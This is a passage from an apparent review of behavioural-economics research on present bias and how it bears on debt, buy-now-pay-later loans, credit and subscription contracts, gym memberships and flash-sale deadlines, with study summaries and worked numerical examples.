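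Customers also chose their own delivery dates. They may order more for tomorrow because they know better what they need, and they may eat better in weeks when they plan ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out either explanation with their data. The study is therefore weak evidence that present bias inflates online orders, and it suggests that any effect on what people put in the basket is small.

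### Present bias and debt

Meier and Sprenger (2010), in *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing*, measured people's preferences using choices with real payoffs and matched the results to their credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and owed significantly more, even after controlling for income and limits on borrowing. However, such choices partly reflect a person's finances, so some people may have looked present-biased because they were in debt. The controls reduce this problem but probably do not remove it.

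In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel (2019) had a record of what people intended, which researchers rarely get. They studied 516 Americans who joined ReadyForZero, an online service for paying off debt, between 2009 and 2012. The average user owed $13,808 on credit cards, almost four times her monthly pay, at an interest rate of nearly 17 percent. On joining, users stated how much they wanted to repay each month. Over the first 90 days, the average user planned to reduce her debt by $2,482 but reduced it by $734, about 70 percent less. At least a quarter of users ended up owing more than when they started.

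Unexpected bills could explain some of this, so the researchers looked for signs of present bias elsewhere in the users' accounts. They checked whether each user spent more on things like restaurant meals, groceries and petrol in the week after payday than in the other week of the pay cycle. A present-biased person does this because she spends freely while the money is there. A person who has run out of cash does it too, so the researchers left out pay cycles in which a user could not have afforded the same spending a week earlier. In the remaining cycles, spending on these items was 6.1 percent higher in the week after payday.

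Kuchler and Pagel also distinguished sophisticated users from naive ones. A sophisticated user expects her future self to waste some of the money she leaves unspent, but to waste less of it when her balance is high, so a high balance gives her more reason to hold back. A naive user expects no waste and so has no such extra reason. The researchers classified a user as sophisticated if her payday spending rose less when she had more money available, and about half qualified. Because heavy spending in one fortnight can reduce both the balance and the appetite for another meal out, they used only balance changes caused by regular payments such as rent.

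For each additional dollar they planned to repay, sophisticated users repaid 55 cents over 90 days and naive users repaid 18 cents. After 180 days, the figures were 52 and 13 cents. The two groups had similar incomes, debts, spending and plans. Self-knowledge should help most with tasks like repaying debt, which require going without now for a later benefit, and here it apparently did.

The strength of users' present bias had a less clear effect. Among sophisticated users, moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of measured impatience added $623 to repayments over 90 days. Among naive users, impatience had no consistent effect, although in the paper's simulations naive borrowers fall 40 percent short of their plans with a β of 0.8 and 92 percent short with a β of 0.6. Kuchler and Pagel argue that no rival explanation they considered, including overoptimism and poor planning skills, predicts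 both the payday pattern and the difference in repayments. This is a good argument that self-knowledge matters, but weaker evidence of how much of the $1,748 shortfall present bias caused. Everyone in the sample had also already sought help with debt.

### Buy now, pay later

Shops now separate pleasure from payment mainly through buy now, pay later, a short loan, usually interest-free, that a shopper takes out at the checkout. In the United States, shoppers typically pay a quarter immediately and the rest in three instalments over six weeks, while in continental Europe they often pay the whole amount after 30 days. Lenders such as Klarna and Affirm earn much of their money from shops. They charge the shop around 5 to 8 percent of the price, compared with 2 to 3 percent for a credit card, according to Di Maggio, Williams and Katz (2022) in *Buy Now, Pay Later Credit*. Shoppers who miss an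 instalment often owe a late fee. Worldwide volume rose from about $50 billion in 2019 to $370 billion in 2023.

Shops presumably accept the higher fees because people buy more. The best evidence that they do comes from a randomised trial at a German online furniture shop, analysed in *The Economics of "Buy Now, Pay Later"* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2024). For about two weeks in early 2022, the shop showed the pay-later option to 74,128 customers at the checkout and hid it from 948 others. The option raised the share of customers who bought something by 9 percentage points, or 13 percent, and those who bought spent 4 to 8 percent more. Together, this raised revenue per customer by 18 to 21 percent. When the shop ran a similar trial with PayPal, sales did not rise comparably, so customers were responding to more than being offered a popular way to pay.

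Present bias can explain the extra sales without implying that anyone overspent. The furniture took 26 days to arrive on average, and payment was due 14 days after delivery. Without the pay-later option, a customer short of money had to bear the cost immediately but wait for the pleasure. With a β of 0.75, she would buy a €300 cabinet only if it was worth at least €400 to her. With the option, both the cost and the pleasure were in the future, so she would buy the cabinet if it was worth more than €300, as she would have planned in advance. In the beta-delta model, paying later therefore corrected a tendency to buy too little. Under hyperbolic discounting, she could overspend slightly, since with k = 0.01 a day she would buy the cabinet even if it was worth as little as €270 to her.

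A shortage of cash explains the same results equally well. The option to pay later raised the chance of a purchase by over 13 percentage points for customers near the bottom of the credit score range and by less than 5 points for those near the top. Customers with high scores often chose to pay later too, but when they could not, they paid another way.

Berg and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which the free loan works as a hidden discount. A customer with a 5 percent chance of never paying expects to pay €95 for a €100 item. Poorer customers are also probably less willing to pay the full price, so the shop can attract them without cutting the price for everyone else. Under this explanation, customers don't have to be present-biased or short of cash, although only about 2 percent of the pay-later purchases ended in default.

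In a companion study of the same shop, Burg and Keil found that the option made impulsive customers 13 percent more likely to buy. They identified these customers by behaviour such as brief browsing and clicking on advertisements, and treated quick decisions and returned goods as signs of impulse buying. Guttman-Kenney doubts these measures. Someone who browses briefly may already know what she wants, and someone who returns a lamp may have ordered two to compare at home, which is easier when she has not yet paid for either. He considers the results consistent with a shortage of cash, and adds that present bias is harder to establish for a small, simple, interest-free loan than for a credit card. A fixed repayment schedule may even help people with poor self-control clear their debts.

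### What people with savings do

Shoppers with savings provide a better test, since neither a lack of cash nor simple present bias gives them much reason to respond to being able to pay later without interest. Di Maggio and colleagues followed the bank and card transactions of about 10 million Americans. People's total spending rose by about $130 in the week they first used buy now, pay later, and it stayed higher for the next 24 weeks. Only about $30 of that first week's increase went through the new loans.

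That comparison could mislead, because people may try a new kind of credit just when they have a lot to buy. The researchers therefore also used the dates when shops that a consumer already visited began to offer it. With this method, they estimated a lasting increase of about $60 a week, mostly in retail spending. The estimate depends on shops not adopting the option just as their customers' spending was about to rise for other reasons. It is also surprisingly large, at roughly $3,000 a year from loans that mostly run for six weeks.

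Spending also rose among people who were saving money or already had savings. The researchers calculated that the overall response was too large for ordinary models of borrowing to explain, even with tight limits on credit. They suggest a "liquidity flypaper effect", in which money available for one kind of purchase tends to be spent on it. If a shopper keeps a rough mental budget for clothes, an offer of credit for clothes seems to enlarge that budget, even if she could have paid from savings.

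Jose, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Buy Now, Spend More, Pay Later*, tested a similar idea for the Central Bank of Ireland. They gave 3,001 people an imaginary €1,000 for a holiday and asked them to choose between cheap and luxury versions of sunglasses, headphones and shoes. One group had to pay by debit card and another in three instalments. The instalment group spent 4.39 percent more, about €15. The screen deducted only the first instalment from their balance, so after three purchases they saw about €880 left, while the debit card group saw about €665.

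Everyone could then buy a €270 concert ticket using either payment method, so both groups had the same access to credit. About 43 percent of the instalment group bought the ticket, compared with 35 percent of the debit card group. Only about a quarter of the instalment group correctly recalled how much they still owed, while three quarters of the debit card group did. Nobody received anything or gave anything up, so there was no immediate pleasure for present bias to act on. The higher balance on the screen is a simpler explanation, and a banking app creates the same impression in real life.

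However, the study found that when people could choose how to pay, having the pay-later option did not significantly raise their spending, perhaps because only 18 to 25 percent took it in the first two rounds. By contrast, Free Press Journal's *Pay Later, Buy More* describes seven experiments with over 1,700 Americans in which adding a pay-later option made the purchase seem a better deal and led fewer people to abandon it.

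Maesen and Ang (2024) studied a large American retailer and ran three experiments for *Buy Now Pay Later*. They offer a related explanation, arguing that instalments make people feel less financially constrained. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Customers spend 10% more thanks to buy now, pay later services* (2024) reports their estimates that instalments raised the chance of buying by 9 percentage points and the amount spent by about 10 percent. The increases were greater among people at risk of financial difficulty and among those who usually paid by credit card. The first group may well have been short of cash, but shoppers with a working credit card could already delay payment.

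These experiments make it unlikely that present bias is the main reason buy now, pay later raises spending. The bias could still matter for people who are short of cash and buying something to enjoy immediately, such as a takeaway or clothes they carry out of the shop, but none of these studies isolated that group.

### Who wants to pay later, and what happens to them

Demand for buy now, pay later is concentrated among people with little room to borrow. Aidala, Koşar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Consumer Demand for "Buy Now, Pay Later"*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study revised in February 2026, asked Americans how likely they were to choose various payment plans. About 22 percent placed a positive value on the standard plan, close to the share who use it. Among people with low credit scores or credit cards at their limit, more than half did.

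This looks more like a shortage of cash than present bias, which also affects people whose credit cards aren't full. The average person would have paid to avoid the plan, even though it amounts to a free loan. Perhaps many people dislike owing money or keeping track of instalments. Some may be aware of their own present bias and distrust themselves with easy credit, but the survey did not test this.

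Researchers disagree about how buy now, pay later loans affect users' finances. *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (deHaan, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) used banking data on 10.6 million Americans and found that overdraft charges, credit card interest and card fees rose quickly for new users compared with non-users. Di Maggio and colleagues also found more overdraft and late fees. But Papich (2022), as summarised by Aidala and colleagues, studied the loans' gradual introduction in Walmart stores across the United States and found fewer missed debt payments and higher credit scores, especially among people whose scores had been low.

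Papich compared places with and without access to the loans, which avoids the problem that people may start using them because their finances are already getting worse. That problem affects the study by deHaan and colleagues more. But the studies also measured different things. Lenders reported little about these loans to credit bureaus at the time, so a credit score could improve while a borrower fell behind on her instalments. Overdraft fees would reveal this sort of trouble sooner.

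Rising fees do not show that present bias is responsible. A borrower who is naive about her present bias might intend to keep enough in her account for the third instalment and then spend it, as Kuchler and Pagel's users did with their repayment money. A borrower without present bias might pay the same fee because her hours at work were cut. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the borrower planned or whether she regretted the purchase, and there is little of either. *The Psychology of BNPL*, a systematic review published in January 2026, found plenty of research on impulse buying with these loans and relatively little on regret.

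## Credit and subscription contracts that profit from overconfidence about self-control

A borrower who spends the money she meant to keep for her third instalment pays a late fee she never expected. Economists who study such contracts use "exploitation" narrowly, to mean profit that exists only because the buyer misjudges her own later behaviour. The seller need not hide anything, since the borrower may have understood every term and been wrong only about what she would do. By the same definition, a seller does not exploit a customer who signs up for a subscription knowing she will be slow to cancel, however long she goes on paying.

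### A loan that is cheap if she repays on time

The best-known model of exploitation in lending is in Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010). It has three periods. At the start, the borrower decides how much to borrow and signs a contract that lists several ways to repay. A month later she picks one and pays the first instalment, and a month after that she pays the rest. Her true β is the weight she will give to the last payment when she chooses, and her believed β is the weight she expects to give it.

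In the model, the borrower borrows too much because she is wrong about how she will repay. Present bias alone should not make her overspend, since both the pleasure and the cost lie in the future when she signs. She is borrowing for something she will enjoy later, such as a repaired house.

In a simplified version, she borrows $100 and may repay either $100 next month, or $20 next month and $105 the month after. Suppose for now that every dollar she repays hurts equally. When she signs, she believes that next month her β will be 0.80. The slower schedule would then feel like 20 + 0.80 × 105 = $104, so she plans to repay $100. But her β turns out to be 0.75, and the slower schedule feels like 20 + 0.75 × 105 = $98.75. She chooses it and pays $125 in all. If lending costs the lender nothing, its profit is $25, all of it from her mistake about her β.

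Misjudging her β by only 0.05 cost her a quarter of the loan. The slower schedule tempts anyone with a β below about 0.76, and the lender profits whenever a borrower's true β is below that threshold and her believed β is above it. A slightly more accurate belief would not have protected her, because if she had believed that her β would be 0.76, the lender could have raised the last payment to $106. She would have expected the slower schedule to feel like $100.56, but it would have felt like $99.50, and she would have paid $126.

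The loss is so large because the borrower cannot put off $5 for a small charge. She must either put off $80 and pay $25 to do so, or put off nothing. A borrower who slightly misjudges her self-control therefore ends up with a completely different repayment schedule from the one she planned.

### What competition changes

Suppose a second lender copies the repayment terms but lends $110. It still earns $15, and the borrower switches because she expects to receive $110 and repay $100. Lenders keep outbidding each other until the loan reaches $125. A lender that offers $100 for $100, with no option to delay, attracts nobody who believes she will repay on time. It could warn borrowers that they are likely to delay, but each would think the warning applied to someone else.

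In this version, the borrower loses nothing, since she receives $125 and repays $125. The harm appears only with the convex costs that Heidhues and Kőszegi use, under which each further dollar repaid in the same month hurts more than the one before. Suppose that repaying x dollars in one month hurts her by x²/100. The fiftieth dollar then hurts as much as a borrowed dollar helps, so her best plan is to borrow $100 and repay $50 in each month. The table applies the model's solution to these costs for a borrower with a β of 0.75.

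| | Borrows | Plans to repay | Actually repays | Net benefit she expects | Net benefit she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, competing lenders | $100 | $50 + $50 | $50 + $50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overconfident, competing lenders | $116.70 | $76.40 + $0 | $50 + $66.70 | 58.3 | 47.2 |
| Overconfident, only one lender | $58.30 | $76.40 + $0 | $50 + $66.70 | 0 | −11.1 |

The repayment terms are the same whether the overconfident borrower faces one lender or many. Competition doubles her loan, which benefits her, but she still borrows too much and leaves too much of the repayment for the last month. She chooses this contract because it looks better to her than the sophisticated borrower's contract (58.3 against 50).

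With these numbers, she loses about 6 percent of the benefit of borrowing. She would lose half if her β were 0.5, and less than 1 percent if it were 0.9. Heidhues and Kőszegi emphasise that tiny errors of self-knowledge can cause large losses, but the loss is large only if present bias is strong. A borrower who underestimates her self-control loses nothing. She would refuse a contract that tempts her to delay, so lenders gain nothing by misleading her.

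Competition can also draw in too many customers. *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2015) argues that card companies spend what they earn from naive customers on free cards and perks to attract more of them. Some people then take a card that costs more to provide than it is worth to them. In 2009, issuers earned roughly $932 in interest and fees from each American household with a card. If those households had expected to pay nothing, and an annual fee of $90 would have deterred 10 percent of them, the waste would have come to $466 per household.

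This figure is probably too high. It counts all interest as unexpected, and it implies that the country would have been better off banning credit cards. The estimate falls to $214 if households expected to pay $300 a year. It also halves if customers respond half as strongly to the expected price. Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no study measuring that response.

### Allowing small delays

If the harm comes from the lack of small steps, a regulator could require lenders to offer them. In the 2010 model, this means charging a single interest rate on whatever the borrower postpones. Suppose she owes $87.50 next month and can postpone any part of it at a charge of one third. With the same convex costs and a β of 0.75, she pays $50 next month and $50 the month after, which is her ideal schedule. If she believed her β would be 0.80, she expected to pay $51.38 and then $48.17. She misjudged the total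 by 45 cents, compared with $40 under the contract with the penalty.

A charge of one third is steep, but it keeps her from delaying more. A cap on interest rates could therefore hurt sophisticated borrowers with a low β, who want an expensive loan for that reason. The ban on large penalties also has drawbacks, since very naive borrowers can still make serious mistakes and lenders extend less credit. In the model, however, the reduction in credit is a gain, because overconfident people had been borrowing too much.

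When lenders cannot tell naive borrowers from sophisticated ones, sophisticated borrowers lose from the ban, because the fees that naive borrowers paid had made everyone's loans cheaper. Heidhues and Kőszegi calculate that borrowers as a whole still gain, provided the naive ones are not too naive. But every borrower in the model believes she is sophisticated, so all of them would oppose the ban.

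### Whether lenders have an innocent reason

The model's contract resembles some real ones. When Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote, most American credit cards charged no interest to customers who cleared their balance within the month, but charged it on all purchases if a customer left even $1 unpaid. (The Credit CARD Act of 2009 stopped lenders from charging interest on the part a customer had repaid in time.) Shops sold goods with six months of free credit, then charged interest from the day of purchase if the customer had not finished paying. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a shopper who picks the most expensive television she thinks she can pay off in six months, so even slight overconfidence leads her to choose one she will not pay off in time.

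Low introductory ("teaser") rates attract customers in a similar way. Haiyan Shui and Lawrence Ausubel found that people choosing a credit card gave too much weight to a low introductory rate and too little to how long it lasted. These customers seem to have underestimated how much they would borrow after the rate rose. That is consistent with overconfidence about self-control, but people who pay little attention to dates would make the same mistake.

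Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that if lenders used these terms to sort well-informed customers by how soon they can repay, the contracts would look different. If borrowers already know that they will repay slowly, a lender can simply sell them a more expensive loan with a longer term. If they don't know yet, the lender should charge them more for a loan that they can reschedule freely, as airlines charge business travellers more for a ticket that they can change. Such a loan would be expensive to repay early and cheap to reschedule, which is the opposite of a credit card. If lenders instead used early repayment to identify reliable customers, prompt payers should be the most profitable, but card companies only about break even on them.

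This is a good case against simple versions of the sorting argument, but Heidhues and Kőszegi did not test their explanation against data on what borrowers expected. They also admit that it does not easily explain why ordinary American mortgages usually had simple instalments and small penalties or none, while more than half of subprime mortgages, the loans for riskier borrowers, penalised early repayment. It seems implausible that only subprime borrowers are present-biased. They suggest the difference arose because borrowers with better credit could easily borrow elsewhere, which would make the trap less profitable.

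### Paying for a gym and staying at home

Subscription customers usually misjudge how much they will use a service and how soon they will cancel it. In a 2004 theory paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out the most profitable contract to offer them. Exercise is unpleasant now and good for customers later, so they overestimate how often they will go to the gym. The gym profits most by charging less per visit than a visit costs to provide, because customers overvalue that discount, and making up the money with a fixed fee. The contract should also renew automatically and take some effort to cancel. For something that is pleasant now but has to be paid for later, such as spending on credit, the seller profits most by charging more than cost for each use, because customers expect to use it less than they will.

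DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for three years. Members who paid the full monthly fee of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month, which came to more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have paid less for the same visits with these passes. The average full-price member paid roughly $1,400 over her membership and could have saved about $600 of it.

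The researchers surveyed 48 people in California, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits a month, while the New England members had averaged 4.17. When asked to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass. This suggests that people choose the monthly fee because they expect to exercise more than they do. But the sample was small, and the people surveyed were not the members whose visits the clubs recorded.

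Members were also slow to leave. Monthly members paid for an average of 2.31 full months, or $187, between their last visit and their cancellation. A fifth took at least four months to cancel. Members could instead choose an annual contract, which cost less per month and expired unless renewed. People who started on the monthly contract paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet after 14 months they were 17 percent more likely to still be members than people who started on the annual one.

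### Putting off a cancellation

Suppose cancelling takes $15 worth of effort and each day of delay wastes $1. A naive member with a β of 0.75 compares $15 for cancelling today with 0.75 × ($15 + $1) = $12 for cancelling tomorrow, and decides to do it tomorrow. She makes the same comparison the next day, and if nothing changes, she never cancels, although she always intends to.

A sophisticated member with the same β knows that tomorrow she will be tempted to put it off again, so if she doesn't cancel today, she may not cancel until much later. A five-day delay feels as bad to her as cancelling now, since 0.75 × (15 + 5) = 15, so she won't wait longer than that. DellaVigna and Malmendier ran a more realistic calculation, in which the effort of cancelling varies from day to day. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 took about five days to cancel, and even one with a β of 0.5 took less than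 15 days. A naive person with a β of 0.7 took over 60 days, about as long as real members.

Forgetting to cancel would also produce long delays, and it would waste as much money as putting it off. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that people who know they are forgetful should avoid contracts that renew automatically, yet nearly 90 percent of members had chosen one. Forgetting also cannot explain why members paid $17 a visit while they were still going.

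People may make both mistakes, overestimating how much they will exercise and later forgetting to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore checked whether the members who paid most per visit were also the slowest to cancel. They were, but the correlation was only about 0.19, which is weak support for a single cause. The researchers also concede that people who overestimate their future efficiency would behave the same way even without a self-control problem.

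A reminder would help a forgetful member but not someone who keeps putting the task off, while a deadline would help a procrastinator even if she had never forgotten. Neither the gym study nor the largest study of American subscriptions, *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025), used reminders or deadlines to tell the two apart. *Selling Subscriptions* followed ten popular services on a large card network and looked at what happened when a customer's credit or debit card expired or the bank replaced it. The customer then usually has to enter new card details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing means cancelling. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2 percent of its original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, it lost about 8 percent a month.

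Many of these customers had apparently been paying for something they no longer wanted. Einav and colleagues fitted two models to the data. In one, customers considered whether to keep the subscription in about one month in six, on average, and this inattention raised the seller's revenue by 87 percent. In the other, customers considered it every month but found it a nuisance to change anything, which raised revenue by 120 percent. Effects ranged from 14 percent for one service to over 200 percent for another.

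The inattention model and the effort model fit about equally well. A card replacement makes leaving effortless and also draws attention to the subscription, so it cannot show which of the two had kept people subscribed. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, because the few studies that compare the two directly point that way, and because nearly 90 percent of consumers in one survey underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The effort model sometimes needed an implausibly large amount of effort to explain the data. Naive present bias could account for that, because it can lead people to put off a $15 nuisance for months, but the researchers had no evidence that distinguished procrastination from simple effort.

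### Readers who saw it coming

The studies of gym members and card customers left out anyone who had foreseen the trouble and declined to sign up. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) included such people in an experiment on 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each reader saw an offer of a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and the others ended automatically. The full price was €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

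With automatic renewal, 35 percent fewer readers subscribed during the trial period, about the same drop as adding €4 to the trial price would have caused. Those who accepted tended to stay subscribed by default, and for several months after the trial, readers who had seen these offers were more likely to be subscribed than those offered a trial without automatic renewal. Many of the extra subscribers did not read the paper. In one comparison, only half of those who stayed on after an automatically renewing trial visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 91 percent of those who had chosen to renew.

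The advantage had reversed by the end of the first year. Over the whole period of up to 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent. The newspaper earned about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw the offer, but by month 16 that gain was no longer statistically significant.

Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46 percent of readers were inert, meaning that in any month they had an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel a subscription they wanted to end. An inert reader who wanted to leave at the end of a four-week trial would therefore expect to pay roughly €175 before cancelling. The researchers conclude that about 92 percent of inert readers knew they were inert, so only about 4 percent of all readers were inert and unaware of it.

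These estimates depend on treating a refusal as a sign of foresight. Readers may also refuse because they distrust a company that makes such an offer, and the researchers found signs of this, since some likely heavy readers stayed away for good. Their model accounts for this effect and estimates it at only about 3 cents a month. The results also concern a small, interested group, as fewer than 0.3 percent of the readers who saw an offer subscribed during the trial. The newspaper told them in advance how to cancel, and people may show less foresight when a seller mentions renewal only in small print.

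Even so, the experiment changes how the earlier studies should be read. Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general, so studies of existing customers will overstate how naive people are. Einav and colleagues' estimate of an 87 percent rise in revenue also assumes that automatic renewal deters nobody from subscribing. The experiment provides little evidence about present bias in particular, because readers can foresee either forgetting or procrastinating. Miller and colleagues found more support for inattention than for other causes.

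Free trials can last much longer than customers need to find out whether they like a service, which is how sellers usually justify them. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theory paper, points out that people can judge a music service within a few days, yet trials often last 30 or 60 days, which gives them more time to forget to cancel. Miller and colleagues estimate that a four-week trial at the newspaper persuaded only about 0.1 percent of those who took it that the paper was worth the full price. Readers could already see many articles for free, so a trial of an unfamiliar product might teach people more.

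### Whether buyers learn

The gym members did not learn quickly from their mistakes, so the contracts could keep profiting from the same customers. Those on monthly contracts paid about $17 a visit in their first six months and almost $23 in the next six, because they went less often but kept their memberships. The annual members who renewed went more often in their second year than all annual members had in their first, but mainly because many infrequent visitors had let their contracts expire. Those visitors could do so without taking any action or learning anything about their self-control.

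The newspaper's readers were much better at foreseeing trouble, perhaps because they had learned from earlier subscriptions. Miller and colleagues found some sign of this when they allowed the rate of inertia to differ between readers who knew about their inertia and those who did not. The readers who knew seemed more prone to it, which could mean that experience had taught them. However, the estimate for the naive group was so imprecise that the two rates could be equal.

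Becoming less overconfident may not help a borrower much. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, someone whose believed β falls from 0.80 to 0.76 while her true β is 0.75 still pays the penalty. She may even accept a worse loan because she thinks its terms will keep her disciplined, and then fail to repay on time. Nageeb Ali has shown in theory that overconfident people should eventually learn how weak their self-control is, because they leave themselves free to give in and can then see how often they do. Heidhues and Kőszegi accept this logic but are puzzled that so many adults with years of such experience are still overconfident.

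## Flash sales and countdown timers

Unlike the gym members who kept putting off a cancellation, shoppers in a flash sale face a deadline. The seller offers a discount for a short, announced period, often with a countdown timer on the page. The theory gives little support to two predictions that follow from the common criticism that these time limits exploit present bias. The predictions are that deadlines work best on the most present-biased shoppers and that they lead those shoppers to buy things they would be better off without. Time limits can still harm shoppers in other ways.

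### Why a deadline stops people from comparing

Suppose a shopper finds a coffee machine she wants, and a rival shop is equally likely to sell it for $20 less or $20 more. Checking the rival's price takes $4 worth of effort. If today's offer stays open, she can check and then buy from whichever shop is cheaper. She saves $20 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so checking gains her $10 on average, well above the $4 of effort it takes.

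If the offer expires before she can come back, she has to pay whatever the rival charges. Half the time she saves $20 and half the time she pays $20 more, so checking saves her nothing on average and takes $4 of effort. Even a rational shopper with no present bias would buy the machine without checking the rival's price. On average, the deadline leaves her $6 worse off than an offer that stayed open.

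This assumes that she wants the machine enough to pay the higher price. If it is worth only $5 more to her than today's price, she loses only $5 by going without it when the rival turns out to be more expensive. Checking the rival's price then gains her $7.50 on average even with the deadline, so she still checks. A deadline is therefore most effective at stopping keen buyers from comparing prices.

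Economists call this search deterrence, making it costly or risky for a buyer to leave and compare other offers. In *Search Deterrence* (2016), Armstrong and Zhou show that the tactic is profitable for a single seller under mild conditions, although sellers can end up worse off when all of them use it. Buyers get products that suit them less well, and they often pay more. The seller may not need to announce a deadline. A customer who comes back has evidently found nothing better, so the seller can charge her more the second time. The result is often the same as if the offer had expired when she left. A 2013 draft by Armstrong and Zhou also covers discounts for buying immediately, which deter search in a similar way.

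Search deterrence works only if the buyer cannot shop around before time runs out. Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019), in *Take it or leave it*, point out that the period usually has to be short and has to start separately for each customer. An offer from a doorstep seller who will not be back in the area meets both conditions, as does a special price that ends with a telephone call, but a weekend sale open to everyone meets neither. A one-hour timer on a web page falls in between, because a shopper can often check a rival's price in another tab within a few minutes.

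Sugden and colleagues list other reasons why shops might hold sales that last for days. A shop may want to let people who watch for bargains pay less than others, change what customers think of as the normal price, or hurry along customers who keep putting off a purchase. Only the last reason has much to do with present bias.

### What present bias adds

Present bias discourages shoppers from comparing prices even without a deadline, because checking takes effort now, while the money saved will buy other things later. Suppose checking the rival shop takes $8 worth of effort instead of $4, and today's offer stays open. A shopper with no present bias checks because the $10 gain exceeds the effort, but a shopper with a β of 0.75 values that gain at only $7.50 and does not check.

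| Effort of checking | No present bias, offer stays open | β = 0.75, offer stays open | Either shopper, offer expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Checks (10 against 4) | Checks (7.50 against 4) | Does not check |
| $8 | Checks (10 against 8) | Does not check (7.50 against 8) | Does not check |

When checking takes effort worth $8, the deadline changes whether the unbiased shopper checks but not whether the biased one does. In this example, deadlines therefore deter fewer people from searching if present bias is common.

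Deadlines also add little to the temptation of a treat. The shopper who gave in to the $40 dinner would also have bought it if the restaurant had promised that price all month. A real price cut would win over more buyers with or without a timer. An offer that expires tonight can even be safer for her than one that stays open, because it can tempt her only once.

People sometimes advise shoppers to sleep on a purchase, which a short deadline makes impossible. In the beta-delta model, waiting overnight doesn't help a shopper, because her β will be the same tomorrow. Waiting does help if she is excited and wrongly assumes the mood will last, in which case the deadline exploits projection bias. It also helps if she might remember overnight that she already owns something similar.

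Deadlines change the behaviour of people who would otherwise wait. Present-biased people wait mainly when the unpleasant part of a purchase comes first, and a deadline can then help them. Suppose a shopper could switch to a cheaper phone plan. Signing up takes $10 worth of effort now and saves her $14 later, but each day of delay reduces the saving by $1. Her β is 0.75, and she is naive about her present bias.

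Today, the saving feels like 0.75 × 14 = $10.50, which exceeds the $10 of effort by 50 cents. But signing up tomorrow feels worth 0.75 × (13 − 10) = $2.25, so she decides to wait. The next day, the saving feels like 0.75 × 13 = $9.75, which is less than the $10 of effort, so she doesn't sign up. She loses the $4 she would have gained by signing up on the first day.

If the phone company withdraws the offer at midnight, she has to sign up today or not at all. She compares $10.50 with $10 and signs up. With these numbers, the deadline helps any naive shopper whose β is between about 0.71 and 0.91, a range that includes most of the published averages for things other than money. A sophisticated shopper with a β of 0.75 signs up today even without the deadline, because she knows that she would lose interest by tomorrow.

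A deadline can also hurry a procrastinator into a bad deal. Suppose she intends to compare phone plans but keeps postponing it because it takes effort. The deadline then makes her sign up without comparing them. Whether she gains depends on how good the offer is, and a seller with a poor offer has at least as much reason to set a deadline as a seller with a good one.

### Four seconds or twelve

Sellers may also benefit if people decide badly in a hurry. Sugden and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 209 people, mostly students at the University of East Anglia. Each participant bought an imaginary good in each of 30 rounds, with a budget of 10 points per round, and kept whatever she did not spend. At the end, the researchers paid her real money for a few rounds chosen at random.

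In every round, six prices appeared one after another on a screen. In half the rounds, one of the first three was a time-limited offer with a countdown clock. It tended to be lower than the others and disappeared after 4 or 12 seconds, while the other prices stayed available until the end. Participants knew how the computer drew the prices, so they could weigh the offer against what they might find by waiting.

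The researchers estimated how often people would accept an offer that was exactly as good, on average, as waiting for the remaining prices, so someone who didn't mind risk would have no reason to prefer either. They expected people with less time to accept more often, but those people accepted less often. In October 2018 they repeated the experiment with 136 new participants and five time limits.

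| Time to decide | Accepted, 2014 | Accepted, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 55% | 52% |
| 8 seconds | | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 69% | 70% |
| 18 seconds | | 61% |

The figure for 2 seconds is misleading because time often ran out while people were still thinking, and the computer counted this as a refusal. Without it, acceptance still tended to rise with the time available. One possible reason in the 2014 study was that people who refused a 12-second offer also had to wait 12 seconds for each later price, so impatient participants might have accepted to avoid the wait. In the 2018 study, later prices always appeared at 4-second intervals, and the pattern remained.

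Hurried participants did not make obviously worse decisions. Participants passed over a lower available price in only 1.7 percent of rounds, whether they had 4 seconds or 12. They also responded sensibly to how low the offer was and how many prices were still to come.

Participants seem to have liked the offers mainly because the price was certain. Sugden and colleagues also gave them matching choices between a sure sum and a lottery, with no prices and no time limit. In the comparable cases, 58 or 59 percent took the sure sum, close to the acceptance rate for offers lasting 4 seconds. The researchers suggest that people with more time think more about the risk of giving up a price they can see for prices they have to imagine. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and call it a conjecture.

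Present bias can hardly explain these choices. Participants received nothing to enjoy during the experiment, and whatever they chose, they were paid at the end of a session lasting about 50 minutes. Still, the experiment does not show that pressure is harmless in a real shop. Comparing a few numbers is much easier than judging a mobile phone contract, and the researchers did not try to make anyone anxious, as a seller waiting on the doorstep for an answer does.

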